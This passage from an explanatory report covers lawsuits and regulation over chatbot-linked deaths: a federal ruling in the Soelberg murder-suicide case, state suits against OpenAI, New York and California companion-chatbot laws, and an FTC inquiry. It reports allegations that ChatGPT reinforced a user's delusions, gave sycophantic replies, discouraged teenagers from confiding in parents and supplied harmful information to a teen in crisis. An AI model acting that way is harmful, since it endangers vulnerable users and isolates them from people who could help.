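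In a related federal case, a judge has ruled only on whether the lawsuit could proceed alongside a similar one in state court. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker from Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his delusions. First County Bank sued in state court on behalf of his mother's estate, and about three weeks later his own estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked for the federal case to be dismissed because of the state one. On 13 April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused, finding that the two weren't similar enough for one to settle the other, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). He didn't consider whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused either death.

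His reasoning bears on the teenage cases. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as writing that whether the model encourages harm to others is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encourages self-harm. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its safeguards in August 2025, when it had human reviewers for threats to other people but described none for users who threatened themselves. The families' lawyers could use that difference to argue that human review of self-harm was feasible.

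### The states' lawsuits

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Character.AI, Google, Meta and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot replies. The attorneys general cited at least six deaths, two of them teenage suicides, and demanded more safeguards and better testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The letter has no legal force, but the companies that received it can't easily claim they didn't know of the concern.

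Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical. The suits therefore shouldn't count as eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public, especially parents, by describing ChatGPT as safe. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states consider even the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ part of a false appearance of safety. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's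 Child Safety Failures*. The Raines say much the same happened to Adam in late March 2025.

The states could win under consumer protection law without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because that law is mainly about whether a company's claims were misleading. They have also alleged a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the health and safety of residents in general, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). That claim is more ambitious and will require them to show actual harm.

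The states can compare OpenAI's August 2025 statement with the company's earlier assurances, while OpenAI can say that it told the public about a weakness within months of Adam's death. The statement would be a better defence for what OpenAI said after August 2025 than for what it said before.

The states want civil penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, and court orders changing how ChatGPT treats them. Some want the company to delete children's data. Geo News reports that they also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they share human values. That demand has little to do with teenagers and suicide, and it could distract from the simpler changes a court might order.

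OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, but that "no system is perfect", according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Outlook India, drawing on an Associated Press report, noted that some of the allegations may predate the launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The states answer that adding safeguards doesn't prove the product is now safe enough. Nine states are suing in nine courts, so OpenAI could win in one and lose in another on nearly the same facts.

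### What California and New York now require

New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, both apply whether or not anyone has died.

| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis response | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, with a referral to a crisis service | A published protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, with a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts |
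| Reminder that the chatbot isn't human | At the start, and every three hours of continued use | At the start if a user could be misled, and every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Reporting | None | Yearly, from July 2027, including the number of crisis referrals |
| Enforcement | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

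Had they been in force when Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer were using Character.AI, both laws would have required the app to have a crisis message, which it lacked at the time.

It is less clear whether the laws cover ChatGPT. California's definition includes chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, and excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT can plausibly do this, and its uses plainly extend beyond the excluded ones. New York's narrower definition covers systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship, partly by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT as a general assistant, even if some users treat it as a friend.

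Neither law deals directly with long conversations. The only rule that depends on length is the three-hour reminder, which is based on time rather than on what the user has written. The lawyers say Adam averaged 3.7 hours a day in March 2025, but if he spread that time over several chats, a company might argue that no single interaction lasted three hours.

The crisis provisions have a similar gap, because a protocol that works on the first message can satisfy them even if it fails later in a conversation. Neither law requires companies to test their chatbots over hundreds of messages, or to respond more strongly when someone has mentioned suicide every night for a month. ChatGPT allegedly referred Adam to a crisis line 74 times, so it might have met the referral requirement while giving him information that safeguards should have blocked.

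The reports California requires may make this problem harder to see. A company has to publish its protocol and tell the state how many referrals its chatbot made. A high number could mean that the safeguard works or that many users keep returning in crisis. Adam's case alone would have added dozens of referrals to the total. A more useful report would include how often harmful replies followed a referral in the same conversation.

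California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, on the day he signed SB 243, because he thought it could amount to a ban on minors using these products. The bill would have come much closer than SB 243 to making companies prove that their safeguards hold up in long conversations. But perhaps no chatbot could have met its standard, since a language model can always produce a harmful reply.

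### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry in September 2025, about two weeks after the Raines sued. It ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, how they make money from keeping users engaged, and what they tell parents about the risks.

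The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies have to answer, but the inquiry itself can't end in a fine. The commission can use what it learns to open a separate investigation.

OpenAI's answers to the questions about testing could be more informative than most of the public record if they cover whether it tested long conversations about self-harm before August 2025 and what it found. But companies' answers in these studies are largely confidential, and the public normally gets only a summary. The commission's last large study of this kind, on social media and video services, began with orders in December 2020, and the report came out in September 2024.
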